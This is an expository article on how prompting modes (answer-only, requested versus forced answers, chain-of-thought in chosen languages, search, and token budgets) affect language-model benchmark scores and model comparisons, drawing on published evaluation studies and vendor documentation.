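# Prompting modes in language-model evaluation: answer-only, chain-of-thought in a chosen language, and search-enabled runs

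## What a prompting mode is

A large language model writes text one piece at a time, computing how likely each possible next piece is and then choosing one. Researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, and the main result is usually accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. Accuracy depends on the *prompting mode*, the set of conditions that fixes what a model may do between receiving a question and giving the answer that is scored. The model may have to answer at once, or it may first write out its reasoning, possibly in a language the evaluator has chosen, or search the web.

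The prompting mode can greatly change a model's score. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The model solved 10.4% of the problems when it had to answer directly, and 40.7% when they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

### The parts of a run

An evaluation run starts from an *item*, a benchmark question with its reference answer. Software called a *harness* then sends prompts to a model, runs any tools, and collects and scores the outputs. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) divide a task in their widely used harness into stages: loading the data, formatting the prompt, sending requests to the model, then post-processing and scoring the outputs.

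The harness first places the question in a *prompt template*, a fixed text with a gap where the question goes. Small choices in the template matter because a model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are word pieces. For most models, an "A" after a space and an "A" at the start of a line are different tokens. *OLMES*, an evaluation standard proposed by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), therefore puts a space before every answer label, so that the letter in the list of options is the same token as the letter the model has to produce.

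The template may also contain *worked examples*, which are other questions with their answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, defined the usual terms. A *zero-shot* prompt has an instruction and no examples, a *one-shot* prompt has one example, and a *few-shot* prompt has several, at that time typically 10 to 100. The examples come before the question and show the model the task and the expected form of the reply, without retraining it.

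A prompting mode also includes the *decoding settings*, the rules for turning the model's probabilities into text. Under greedy decoding, the model always takes the most likely next token. Under sampling, it draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs of the same item can end in different answers. A parameter called temperature sharpens or flattens those probabilities. A *token budget* caps how much the model may write. In the multiple-choice illustration in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), often called HELM, the budget is a single token, enough for one letter.

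An evaluator can also *prefill* the reply by writing its first words and letting the model continue. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) used prefilling to force a direct answer. If an evaluator only asks for a direct answer, the model can still write anything.

The *output* is the text the model writes, and *answer extraction* is the use of a rule or a second model to find the final answer in it. Kojima and colleagues took the first number that fitted the format, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. One of the prompts in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) gives no format for the answer, so the rule falls back on the last number in the text, which would be 376 in the same example. The scorer then compares the extracted answer with the reference. Biderman and colleagues point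 out that without the extraction code and the outputs, it is hard to tell whether a model got the answer wrong or the format wrong.

A *reasoning model* is one whose developer trained it to write reasoning before its answer, usually in a separate field. This is called *built-in reasoning*, while a *prompted chain of thought* appears because the prompt asks for steps or shows examples of them. A *tool call* is output in a set format, such as a search query, that the harness carries out. The harness then adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues writing.

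### A score as a function of four things

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* describes every run by a scenario (the questions), a model with an adaptation procedure (the prompt and its settings), and a metric. Separating the model from the procedure gives a score with four arguments:

S(M, I, P, G) = (1/n) Σ G(M(xᵢ, P), yᵢ)

M is the model, P the prompting mode and G the scorer. I is the set of n items, each with a question xᵢ and a reference answer yᵢ. M(xᵢ, P) is the model's output for xᵢ in mode P. G extracts an answer from that output and returns 1 if it matches yᵢ and 0 otherwise. P has to include the template, the worked examples, the decoding settings, the token budget and any tools, because each affects what the model can do before it answers.

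A gap between two scores is a gap between two models only if I, P and G stay the same. Suppose evaluators run model A in mode P and model B in mode Q, on the same items and with the same scorer. Then

S(A, P) − S(B, Q) = [S(A, P) − S(B, P)] + [S(B, P) − S(B, Q)]

The first bracket is the difference between the models, and the second is the effect of the mode on model B. A reader with only the two published scores cannot separate the two terms.

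Comparing scores from different prompt styles can reverse the ranking of two models. Biderman and colleagues ran several models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with two common prompt styles. In the first, the harness compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer texts. In the second, the model sees the options and the harness compares the probabilities of their letters. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% in the first style and 72.4% in the second, while the larger Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% and 81.3%. Mixtral therefore leads by 6.6 or 8.9 points when both models are tested in the same style. But if Mixtral's score in the first style is compared with Mistral's in the second, Mistral appears to lead by 15.7 points.

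The wording of a prompt can also change comparisons between modes. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Kojima and colleagues tried two wordings of the cue that draws out the final answer. With a cue fitted to the question format, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% without reasoning and 54.8% with it. With the plain cue "The answer is", it scored 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it. Step-by-step reasoning thus raised the score by 42.1 points with the first cue and lowered it by 2.0 with the second. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so the 12.7% is probably due more to replies without a usable "yes" or "no" than to poor reasoning.

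### One problem in four modes

The four modes below all use the same short problem in German: "Lena hat 12 Murmeln. Sie verschenkt 5 und kauft dann 2 Beutel mit je 4 Murmeln. Wie viele Murmeln hat sie jetzt?" (Lena has 12 marbles, gives away 5, then buys 2 bags of 4. How many does she have now?) The answer is 15. Only the instruction after the question changes between modes.

| Mode | Instruction after the question | Typical output | What the score is evidence of |
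|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | "Gib nur die Zahl an." (Give only the number.) | 15 | How often the model reaches the answer without written working |
| Reasoning in German | "Denke auf Deutsch Schritt für Schritt und nenne dann die Antwort." (Think step by step in German, then give the answer.) | 12 − 5 = 7. Zwei Beutel mit je 4 Murmeln sind 8 Murmeln. 7 + 8 = 15. Die Antwort ist 15. | How well the model both understands the problem and works it out in German |
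| Reasoning in English | The same, with "auf Englisch" | She keeps 12 − 5 = 7. Two bags of 4 make 8. 7 + 8 = 15. Die Antwort ist 15. | How well the model handles a German question when it can do the working in English |
| Search | "Du darfst im Internet suchen." (You may search the web.) | A search query, which the harness runs; after the results come back, "Die Antwort ist 15." | What the model and a search engine produce together on the day of the run |

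The interpretations of the first two scores follow *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022), which compared the first three modes, and a fourth that translates the question into English, across ten languages besides English. All of these interpretations assume that the model followed the intended mode. But a model can write out its calculations when told to give only the number, or switch to English halfway through its German reasoning, and its score is still reported under the intended mode.

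The scorer also has to fit the mode. A rule that takes the first number in the output works for the answer-only row but returns 12 for both rows with reasoning. Kojima and colleagues avoided this problem with a second prompt. After the model had reasoned, they fed its text back with a closing cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" and applied their rule only to what came next. Search is of little use on this item because the question contains everything needed to solve it, and the only useful result would be a page with the problem and its solution.

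### From standard prompting to harnesses

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, used the few-shot format that researchers now call standard prompting, in which the prompt gives example questions with answers but no reasoning, then the question to solve. For multiple choice, the paper compared the likelihoods of the possible answers, so the model wrote nothing. The paper's factual questions were "closed-book", meaning that the model could use only the information stored in its parameters.

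In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changed this format only by adding intermediate steps to the answers in the worked examples. Large models then wrote steps of their own. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 after an example with a bare answer, but works its way to the correct answer, 9, after an example with steps. A few months later, Kojima and colleagues showed that one sentence could replace the examples, though examples still helped. On GSM8K, text-davinci-002 scored 15.6% with eight bare-answer examples, 40.7% with the sentence alone, and 48.7% with eight examples that had steps.

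So by mid-2022 one model had at least four defensible scores on one benchmark, and evaluation harnesses were the natural place to standardise test conditions. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* tested 30 models under the same conditions, but also found that no single set of conditions suited every model. OPT (175B) scored 79.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation, when each option had its own prompt without examples. It scored 30.2%, close to chance, when all the options appeared in one prompt after five examples.

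Evaluation harnesses, meanwhile, made the mode a parameter or part of a task's name. In Inspect Evals' *MGSM*, an implementation of the multilingual maths benchmark from the 2022 study above, chain of thought is a parameter that is on by default. The catalogue in NVIDIA's *lm evaluation harness* lists entries such as "adlr_mgsm_native_cot_8_shot", whose name includes the language of reasoning and the number of examples. Such names are clumsy, but they keep the mode attached to the score.

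### OLMES, and what it left open

Gu and colleagues proposed the OLMES standard in June 2024 because published scores were not comparable. They collected the ARC-Challenge scores that different sources reported for the same models. Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B scored 59.4% and 60.2% on one public leaderboard, but 67.6% and 78.6% in the Llama 3 model card. Both sources used 25 examples in the prompt, and the scores differed because the sources posed the questions differently.

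Gu and colleagues distinguish two ways of posing multiple-choice questions. In the multiple-choice formulation, the prompt lists the options with letters, and the harness scores the model's choice of letter. In the cloze formulation, the prompt contains only the question, and the harness inserts each answer text in turn and ranks the texts by probability. Raw probability favours short answers because each additional token multiplies the probability by a factor below one, so evaluators normalise it. For an answer *a* to a question *q*, they divide ln P(a | q) by the number of tokens or characters in *a*, or they use ln [P(a | q) / P(a | "Answer:")], which measures how much the question raises the probability of that answer. The last method helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase, such as "Whirlpool bath" where most people would write "Bathtub".

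The OLMES standard fixes these choices for ten multiple-choice benchmarks, specifying exact prompt formats, five hand-picked examples per task and one normalisation for each task. It also gives a reason for every choice, which earlier harnesses often did not. It requires evaluators to run both formulations and keep the better score, because weak models do better with the cloze version, which uses answer texts, and strong models do better with letters. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight of 15 models scored near chance with letters and above chance with answer texts, while Llama3-70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with answer texts. Two OLMES scores can therefore come from different formulations, but the published table marks which one produced each score. Other harnesses have since adopted the format, and Aleph Alpha's *eval_framework.tasks.benchmarks package* includes an OLMES-style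 ARC as a separate task.

Gu and colleagues wrote the standard for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They left chain-of-thought prompting, extracting answers from generated text and dividing prompts into chat messages to future work. These gaps matter more now that some models have built-in reasoning. A reasoning model writes a *reasoning trace* before its answer, and the harness has to separate the two before scoring the answer. The *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, which Biderman and colleagues maintain, added an option to strip these traces in July 2025. According to Ariel and colleagues, three leading developers no longer let anyone turn off reasoning in their current flagship models. Evaluators can get an answer-only run from those models only by asking for a bare answer or writing the start of the reply.

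When an evaluator can switch search on and off, search is part of the mode P, along with the search engine, the number of queries, the pages the model may open and the date of the run. A prompt template does not record these settings. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* treats a model as a black box that turns text into text, and counts web search among the implementation details inside the box, which works as long as search is built into the model.

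## Answer-only runs: asking for a bare answer and forcing one

An answer-only run is meant to score the answers a model gives without written reasoning. Researchers mostly use it as a baseline. They subtract its accuracy from that of a run with written reasoning to get the *chain-of-thought gain*. A model that solves 30% of a benchmark's problems without written reasoning and 80% with it has a gain of 50 percentage points.

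The subtraction works only if the model answered without reasoning. Ariel and colleagues reviewed 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them, nothing stopped the model from reasoning in writing first. The evaluators had asked for the final answer, shown examples with bare answers, or just posed the question.

### Four procedures on one question

"Direct answering" can mean any of four procedures. An evaluator can switch off a model's built-in reasoning. They can ask for only the answer, which gives a *requested answer*. They can write the start of the answer themselves and stop the model a few tokens later, which gives a *forced answer*. Or they can compare the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed set of options, without having it write anything.

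In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to find the area of a rectangle that is twice as long as it is wide and has a diagonal of 5√5. If the width is x, then x² + (2x)² = 125, so x = 5 and the area is 5 × 10 = 50. The first three rows below show how the model replied. The last row adds option scoring, for a version of the question with four options.

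| Procedure | What the evaluator does | Result | Room for written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in reasoning off | Turns off the reasoning field and asks the question | The full derivation, then 50 | The whole reply |
| Requested answer | Also adds "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning" | The full derivation, then 50 | The whole reply |
| Forced answer | Also starts the reply with "The answer is" and an open answer box | 50 | A few tokens, provided the evaluator then stops the model |
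| Option scoring | Lists 2500, 2, 50 and 25 as A to D and compares the probabilities of the letters | No text; the most probable letter counts as the answer | None |

Switching off built-in reasoning removes the separate field for the reasoning trace, but the model can still reason in its ordinary reply. Qwen3-32B solved the equation there, even when told to skip the reasoning. It complied when Lei and colleagues changed the format of the question. When the prompt included the four options, the model wrote only "C", and when they asked whether 50 was the right area, it wrote only "yes".

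Option scoring rules out written reasoning, but it needs a set of options, and picking 50 from four numbers is easier than finding it without options. Ariel and colleagues note that some recent products, called decision models, only score options in a single pass and return no text.

Evaluators often combine these procedures, and readers can't tell which ones they used from a label such as "direct". If evaluators ask for a bare answer but leave built-in reasoning on, the model may write hundreds of tokens in the reasoning field and then reply "50". The score is then from a reasoning run, even though the reply looks like an answer-only result.

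### How often models reason anyway

Lei and colleagues measured this on six models and six benchmarks. They had GPT-5.5 check whether the text each model wrote before its answer contained at least one step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Restating the question did not count. Five human annotators labelled a sample of the same texts and agreed with GPT-5.5's labels 98.8% of the time on average. The table gives the share of replies with visible reasoning.

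| Type of question | Built-in reasoning off | Also told to answer without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.15% | 0.12% |
| Multiple choice | 45.57% | 5.39% |
| Open-ended (mathematics) | 99.69% | 62.00% |

On open-ended mathematics, switching off built-in reasoning hardly ever produces a direct answer, and an explicit request does so less than half the time. Among the five models whose reasoning can be fully disabled, the request lowered average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks by about 15 points, while accuracy on yes-or-no questions stayed near 85%. A model that doesn't follow the request therefore has an advantage over one that does, and differences in "direct" scores partly reflect how often each model failed to answer directly.

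The format of a question affects how often a model gives a bare answer, even when the underlying problem stays the same. Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice mathematics questions with numeric answers in two other formats, then ran Qwen3-32B with its reasoning off and no further request. In the original format, 10.5% of replies were bare answers. When the prompt proposed an answer and asked whether it was correct, 62.5% of replies were bare answers, and accuracy was almost the same (78.9% against 77.8%). When the model had to produce the number itself, it never gave a bare answer, and accuracy fell to 52.6%.

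Both behaviours can also occur within one benchmark. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and university subjects, the same model gave bare answers to 95.5% of the humanities questions but only 36.4% of those in science, technology and mathematics. The model's overall score therefore combines mostly bare answers in some subjects with mostly worked-out answers in others.

### What this does to measured gains

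Ariel and colleagues ran the largest test of how much these differences matter. They took 29 open-weight models of up to 35 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families, and had each model answer every question in three ways. For a prompted chain of thought, they added "Let's think step by step." For a requested answer, they told the model to give only the final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of an answer box into the model's reply and let it add at most 16 tokens. They switched off built-in reasoning throughout.

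The questions came from four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, BIG-Bench Hard and HotpotQA. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems, of which they used the 398 with numeric answers. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of logic and language tasks, and HotpotQA's questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages in the prompt. They ran HotpotQA last, to test their findings from the other three, and allowed forced answers 64 tokens there because some of the answers are long names. Because small changes in wording affect scores, they ran every condition under 24 randomly drawn prompt templates. They repeated the experiment with six larger models, the largest with 675 billion parameters. They also repeated it with Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship, on 100 questions per benchmark.

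They measure unwanted reasoning by *w*, the share of a model's requested answers that exceed 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. On average, *w* was 43% on both mathematics benchmarks and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, *w* ranged from 0% for some models to 100% for others.

Length is only a rough sign of reasoning. In a sample of 2,525 requested answers labelled by a language model, 63% of the long answers on GSM8K contained a reasoning step, compared with 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. Most of the other long answers only added text, for example by repeating the question. Almost no short answers contained a reasoning step, so *w* is best read as an upper bound on how often a model reasons. The bound was tight for Qwen4-Max, which gave long answers to 76% of the questions on both mathematics benchmarks. All 80 of its long answers in the sample contained reasoning.

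The long answers also scored closer to chain-of-thought answers than to forced ones. On the MATH-500 questions that models answered at length, requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for answers after a chain of thought. On the questions they answered briefly, requested and forced answers scored similarly, at 24.3% and 27.9%. Models were also more likely to write a long answer when the question was hard, which is when reasoning helps most.

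Two of the larger models show what this does to a comparison. These are their GSM8K results, counting a correct answer in any format.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of long requested answers (*w*) | 41% | 0% |
| Accuracy, requested answer | 56.4% | 56.5% |
| Accuracy, forced answer | 34.5% | 56.2% |
| Accuracy, chain of thought | 95.1% | 96.8% |
| Gain over requested answer (points) | 38.8 | 40.4 |
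| Gain over forced answer (points) | 60.6 | 40.6 |

The Mistral model gains slightly more from a chain of thought than the Llama model when the baseline is requested answers, but the Llama model gains 20 points more when the baseline is forced answers. The two models look equally good at answering directly only because the Llama model wrote out its reasoning for many of its "direct" answers.

Among the 29 models, about one pair in five swapped places when the baseline changed (18% on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K, 21% on MATH-500). Even of the 314 MATH-500 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points with both baselines, 50 changed order. Among the six larger models, 9 of 45 comparisons on the same three benchmarks flipped when the baseline changed. Changing the template had much less effect, and 92% to 96% of pairs kept the same order across two random templates with the same baseline.

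### Rewording the request

A requested answer also depends on how the evaluator phrases the request. Ariel and colleagues reran the two mathematics benchmarks with four wordings of the request, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. On GSM8K, changing the wording reversed the order of 13% of pairs when they measured gains against requested answers, but only 1% when they measured gains against forced answers. Some models reasoned much more under one wording than another, and for all of these models, requested accuracy rose with *w* while forced accuracy stayed flat.

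They also tried two extreme wordings on GSM8K. With no instruction about working, every model always wrote long answers, and switching to forced answers changed the order of 49.8% of pairs. When they forbade the models to show any working "under any circumstances", the models still wrote long answers a third of the time, and switching changed the order of 16.3% of pairs. Accuracy with forced answers ranged only from 22.8% to 25.1% across the six wordings. A stricter request therefore reduces the reasoning in the baseline, but even a very strict one leaves a good deal of it.

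### Correcting for the reasoning

If an evaluator knows *w*, they can estimate one gain from the other. Let C be a model's accuracy with a chain of thought, F its accuracy with forced answers and R its accuracy with requested answers. Suppose that the model's long requested answers have accuracy C and its short ones accuracy F. Then

R = wC + (1 − w)F

and subtracting both sides from C gives

C − R = (1 − w)(C − F)

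The left side is the gain over requested answers. The right side, which Ariel and colleagues call the corrected gain, is the gain over forced answers, reduced by the share of questions the model already answered at length.

On all 398 MATH-500 problems under eight templates, Qwen4-Max scored 16.0 points higher with written reasoning than with forced answers. When asked for a bare answer, it gave a long one 79% of the time, so the corrected gain is 0.21 × 16.0 = 3.4 points. The observed gain over requested answers was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.9. Because the model was reasoning in writing most of the time in both conditions, the 2.7 points alone would understate how much it benefits from written reasoning.

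Across the 29 models, gains over forced answers and gains over requested answers ordered 84 of 406 model pairs differently on MATH-500. The correction reduced this number to 24. On GSM8K, it reduced the number from 83 to 48. The formula's assumption is only roughly true, though. In the median model on MATH-500, long requested answers closed just under half of the gap between forced and chain-of-thought accuracy.

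The correction did not help on HotpotQA, for two reasons. First, long answers are often just long names, and only 20% of them contained any reasoning, so *w* mostly measures something other than reasoning. A 64-token threshold avoids counting the names but finds only 13% of the answers that do contain reasoning. Second, a chain of thought hardly helps on HotpotQA. The median gain was 0.7 points, which left almost nothing for the correction to reduce, and it can only reduce gains. The two baselines still ordered 21% of model pairs differently, because small differences are enough to reorder models whose gains are all close to zero.

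### Published conclusions that depend on the baseline

The choice of baseline also affects claims about which models benefit from a chain of thought. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that it helped only at about 100 billion parameters. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues reported in *Prompting science report 2* (2025) that it was most helpful for models that do not reason unprompted, often older or smaller ones. Ariel and colleagues point out that the 2025 baseline asked models for a bare answer but did not force one, which understates the gain for any model that reasons unprompted.

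The paper's own data include eight series of models, each released by one developer in several sizes. On MATH-500, the gain from a chain of thought grew with model size in seven series when answers were requested and in four when they were forced. On BIG-Bench Hard, it grew in six series with requested answers and in all eight with forced answers, so the bias does not always favour the same conclusion. The relation between gain and ability changed more consistently. On MATH-500, stronger models gained much more than weaker ones when answers were forced, but almost no more when answers were requested. The gain was 1.066 points larger for each additional point of accuracy with forced answers, and only 0.033 points larger for each additional point with requested answers.

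Showing a model five example GSM8K questions with bare answers lowered its requested accuracy by 5.67 points on average but raised its forced accuracy by 2.87 points. The examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning when answers were requested, cutting *w* from 43.7% to 4.0%. This loss of reasoning is part of the measured effect on requested accuracy, but not on forced accuracy, because forced runs never included written reasoning.

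These errors matter to anyone who uses published gains to choose models. Ariel and colleagues imagined a team that can run chain-of-thought on only a third of its models and asks the rest for bare answers. If the team picked the third with the largest gains over forced answers, it lost 13.08 points per chosen model on MATH-500, 8.80 on GSM8K and 2.98 on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with picking by gains over requested answers. The opposite mistake lost between 2.42 and 3.00 points on these benchmarks. A team that does not yet know how it will run its models can split its trial questions between the two baselines, which gave a smaller worst-case loss than either baseline alone on all four benchmarks.

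### Which baseline to use

The main argument for asking for a bare answer, rather than forcing one, is that it matches ordinary use. Most people who want a short answer ask for one, and almost nobody writes the first words of the model's reply. If a model reasons for a few lines despite the request, its users benefit from that reasoning too. The resulting score is therefore good evidence of how the model will do when users ask for a bare answer, but weak evidence of what it can do without written reasoning.

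Forced answers are better evidence of the latter, but forcing can change more than the reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the 29 models, gave long requested answers to only 4% of the MATH-500 questions, yet it scored 36.2% with requested answers and 50.7% with forced ones. Starting the reply for it improved its score for some reason unrelated to written working. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the larger models, also scored about 10 points higher with forced answers on both mathematics benchmarks, although it wrote almost no long answers.

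In the experiments of Lei and colleagues, forcing a bare answer did more harm. They started the model's reply with "The answer is" and an open box, set no short limit on the rest of the reply, and scored whatever was in the first box. Some models closed the box, explained their answer and then gave a second one. Others reasoned inside the box, left it empty or never closed it. Compared with only switching off built-in reasoning, forcing lowered the average accuracy of the four models that accept a started reply from 83.78% to 32.76% on open-ended mathematics, from 77.68% to 59.93% on multiple choice, and from 83.85% to 74.66% on yes-or-no questions.

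Lost reasoning probably explains much of the drop in mathematics, but it can explain little of the drop on yes-or-no questions. When Lei and colleagues asked for a bare answer without forcing one, almost no reply to those questions contained visible reasoning, yet accuracy was still about 9 points higher than with the forced prefix. The prefix itself, or scoring only the first box, more likely caused that difference. Forcing seems to have disturbed the models less in Ariel and colleagues' design, where the median model's short requested answers scored 0.1 points below its forced answers on MATH-500 and 3.4 points below them on GSM8K. When they repeated the forced runs on BIG-Bench Hard with the model restricted to each question's possible answers, so that no reply could be malformed, changing the baseline still reversed 21% of pairs.

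A forced-answer score is a reasonable estimate of accuracy without written reasoning, as long as the evaluator checks that the model can properly continue a reply that has been started for it. One check is to compare the forced answers with the short answers the model gives to the same questions when asked for them. If the two differ a lot, the prefix is affecting more than whether the model writes out its reasoning.

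### How much mathematics models solve without writing

Forced answers also show which problems a model can solve without written steps. Qwen4-Max, the strongest model that Ariel and colleagues tested, solved 90.2% of its grade-school problems from GSM8K and 83.9% of its MATH-500 questions with forced answers. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 69.2% and 56.6%, and the median of the 29 smaller models was 25.9% and 22.3%. All of them did better with a chain of thought, but Qwen4-Max gained only 6.1 points on GSM8K, even compared with forced answers.

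In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) got very different results on harder competition problems. They used the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. They normally gave each model a reasoning trace that it had written earlier and asked for the answer. In one condition, they left out the trace and either let the model write freely or started its reply with "Thus, the answer is".

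| Model | With its trace, started reply | Without the trace, writing freely | Without the trace, started reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.00% | 28.33% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-671B | 88.67% | 46.33% | 0.00% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.33% | 7.00% | 4.00% |

In the runs "without reasoning", the first two models had solved a good share of the problems by reasoning again in the reply. When the reply had to continue from the prefix, they solved none in 300 attempts each. The prefix could lower GPT-OSS-120B's score much less, because that model solved few problems even when it could write freely. When the reasoning trace was included, the prefix made almost no difference to any of the three models, so it did not stop them from giving an answer they already had.

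How much accuracy a model loses by answering at once depends on the task. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, DeepSeek-V3.1's score fell from 67.17% to 46.97% when Chen and colleagues started its reply for it and left out the reasoning trace, but this was still far above the 25% expected from guessing. OLMo-3.1's score rose slightly, from 32.32% to 35.86%. The AIME zeros come from models that Qwen4-Max and other current flagships have overtaken, so they do not establish the limit for today's strongest models.

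Researchers use answer-only scores to measure what a written trace contributes. Chen and colleagues shuffled and deleted parts of traces to see which parts the final answer depended on. In all their main tests, they wrote the start of the model's reply, because a model that is free to write can solve the problem again without using the damaged trace. With this prefix, a correct AIME answer from OLMo or DeepSeek had to come from the trace.

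Forced-answer scores also limit what an evaluator can infer from a trace. If a model solves a problem with a forced answer, it did not need written steps, and any steps it writes in another run may not be what produced the answer. If the forced answer is wrong but the answer after reasoning is correct, this suggests that the written steps helped, unless the forcing prefix itself caused the error. The model may still do intermediate computation internally when it writes no steps, and Lei and colleagues limit their definition of "no-thinking" to visible text.

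### Models whose reasoning cannot be switched off

Many of the newest commercial models no longer allow some or all of these procedures. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* lists Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 among the models that reject any request to turn reasoning off. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts such a request unless the user has chosen one of the two highest effort levels. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the lowest setting removes the reasoning before the reply and leaves only short progress notes between tool calls. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support a reasoning effort of "none", while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. Google states in its cloud documentation that users cannot turn off reasoning in Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

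Forcing an answer is also often impossible. Anthropic rejects requests that supply the start of the reply for Claude 4.6 and all later models, whether or not reasoning is on, so even for Haiku 5.5 an evaluator can only turn reasoning off and ask for a bare answer. Option scoring needs the model's probabilities, but OpenAI does not return them when a GPT-6 model is reasoning, and Astra always reasons.

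A very short token limit does not solve this, because reasoning tokens count towards the limit on Claude models. A cap of 16 tokens would usually cut the model off while it was still reasoning, before it gave any answer. Forced answers are still possible with open-weight models and some commercial ones. Qwen4-Max's interface, for example, lets the user start the reply, which is how Ariel and colleagues obtained its forced scores.

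For a model like Opus 5.5, then, the only answer-only run left is a requested answer with built-in reasoning on. Anthropic has the model adjust whether and how much it reasons to the complexity of the request, so some responses may contain no reasoning. When the model does reason, the response contains a separate reasoning block, even if its text is hidden, so an evaluator can count the responses that have one. That count serves the same purpose as *w*. Scoring only the responses without a reasoning block would not give a fair answer-only score, because those are likely to be for questions that were easy for the model.

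## Chain-of-thought runs: prompted reasoning, built-in reasoning and token budgets

A score labelled "with chain of thought" can come from four kinds of run. The evaluator may instruct the model to reason step by step, show it worked examples with reasoning steps, switch on its built-in reasoning, or sample several solutions and take the most common answer. The gain from chain of thought depends on which of these the evaluator used and on the answer-only baseline.

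### Four kinds of run

To repeat any of these runs, another evaluator needs the exact model version, prompt template, decoding settings, token budget and extraction rule, along with details specific to that kind of run.

| Kind of run | Where the reasoning comes from | What else a rerun needs |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger sentence | A request such as "Let's think step by step" | The exact wording, and whether built-in reasoning was on as well |
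| Worked examples | Example solutions that the model imitates | The full text of the examples and their order |
| Built-in reasoning | The model's training | The effort level, and whether the budget covers the trace or the whole output |
| Vote | Several sampled solutions to the same question | The number of samples, the temperature, and the rule for ties and unreadable answers |

The wording of the trigger sentence seems to matter little. Ariel and colleagues tried four wordings on their 29 models and compared how much each model gained. On both mathematics benchmarks, switching wordings changed which model gained more in just under 2% of model pairs. Rewording the request for a bare answer had a much larger effect.

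Worked examples used to help more than they do now. In 2022, text-davinci-002 scored 8 points higher on GSM8K with eight worked examples than with only a trigger sentence. Among the later studies that Ariel and colleagues list, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that worked examples add nothing for strong models like Qwen2.5, and DeepSeek (2025) found that putting examples in the prompt consistently lowered the scores of its reasoning model R1.

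Evaluators control built-in reasoning through an *effort level*, a named setting such as "low" or "max" that affects how much the model reasons. Developers choose these names, so "high" may mean different amounts of reasoning for different models. The meanings of "on" and "off" can also vary. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with reasoning on and off, using each developer's default level for "on". The default was medium for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but high for Claude Opus 4.8. Reasoning can't be fully disabled in Gemini 3.5 Flash, so "off" was its minimal level.

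Voting, usually called *self-consistency*, needs sampling, because greedy decoding would normally produce the same solution every time. The harness extracts an answer from each solution and keeps the most common one. If a model solves a problem in 40% of its attempts and its wrong answers are scattered over many numbers, a vote over enough attempts will almost always be right, but if half of its attempts end in the same wrong number, the vote will almost always be wrong. According to Ariel and colleagues, the 2023 study that introduced voting reported gains in arithmetic of 3% to 6% for a model with 20 billion parameters and 9% to 23% for models with 137 billion and 175 billion.

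Voting is easy to confuse with other ways of using repeated runs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports three results, none of them based on a vote, for Fable 5.1 on Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and web tasks. The model attempted each task three times. It succeeded in 77.8% of attempts, solved 81.5% of the tasks at least once, and solved 73.1% all three times. The 81.5% figure counts a task as solved even if only someone with the answer key could tell which attempt succeeded.

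### Token budgets and unfinished answers

A token budget hardly matters when a model writes a few lines of working. Built-in reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and if the budget runs out before the model reaches its answer, the scorer usually counts the item as wrong. If *t* is the share of outputs that run out and *a* is the accuracy of those that finish, the score is

S = (1 − t) × a

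A low score can therefore come from poor reasoning (a low *a*) or from a budget too small for the way the model writes (a high *t*), and a reader who sees only S can't tell which.

Ariel and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared prompted reasoning with built-in reasoning. Nine of the open-weight models they tested have built-in reasoning that can be turned on or off. They left out one of these, Qwen3.5-9B, because 83.4% of its trial outputs reached the 30,720-token cap. The averages below cover the other eight, seven from the Qwen family and one from Gemma.

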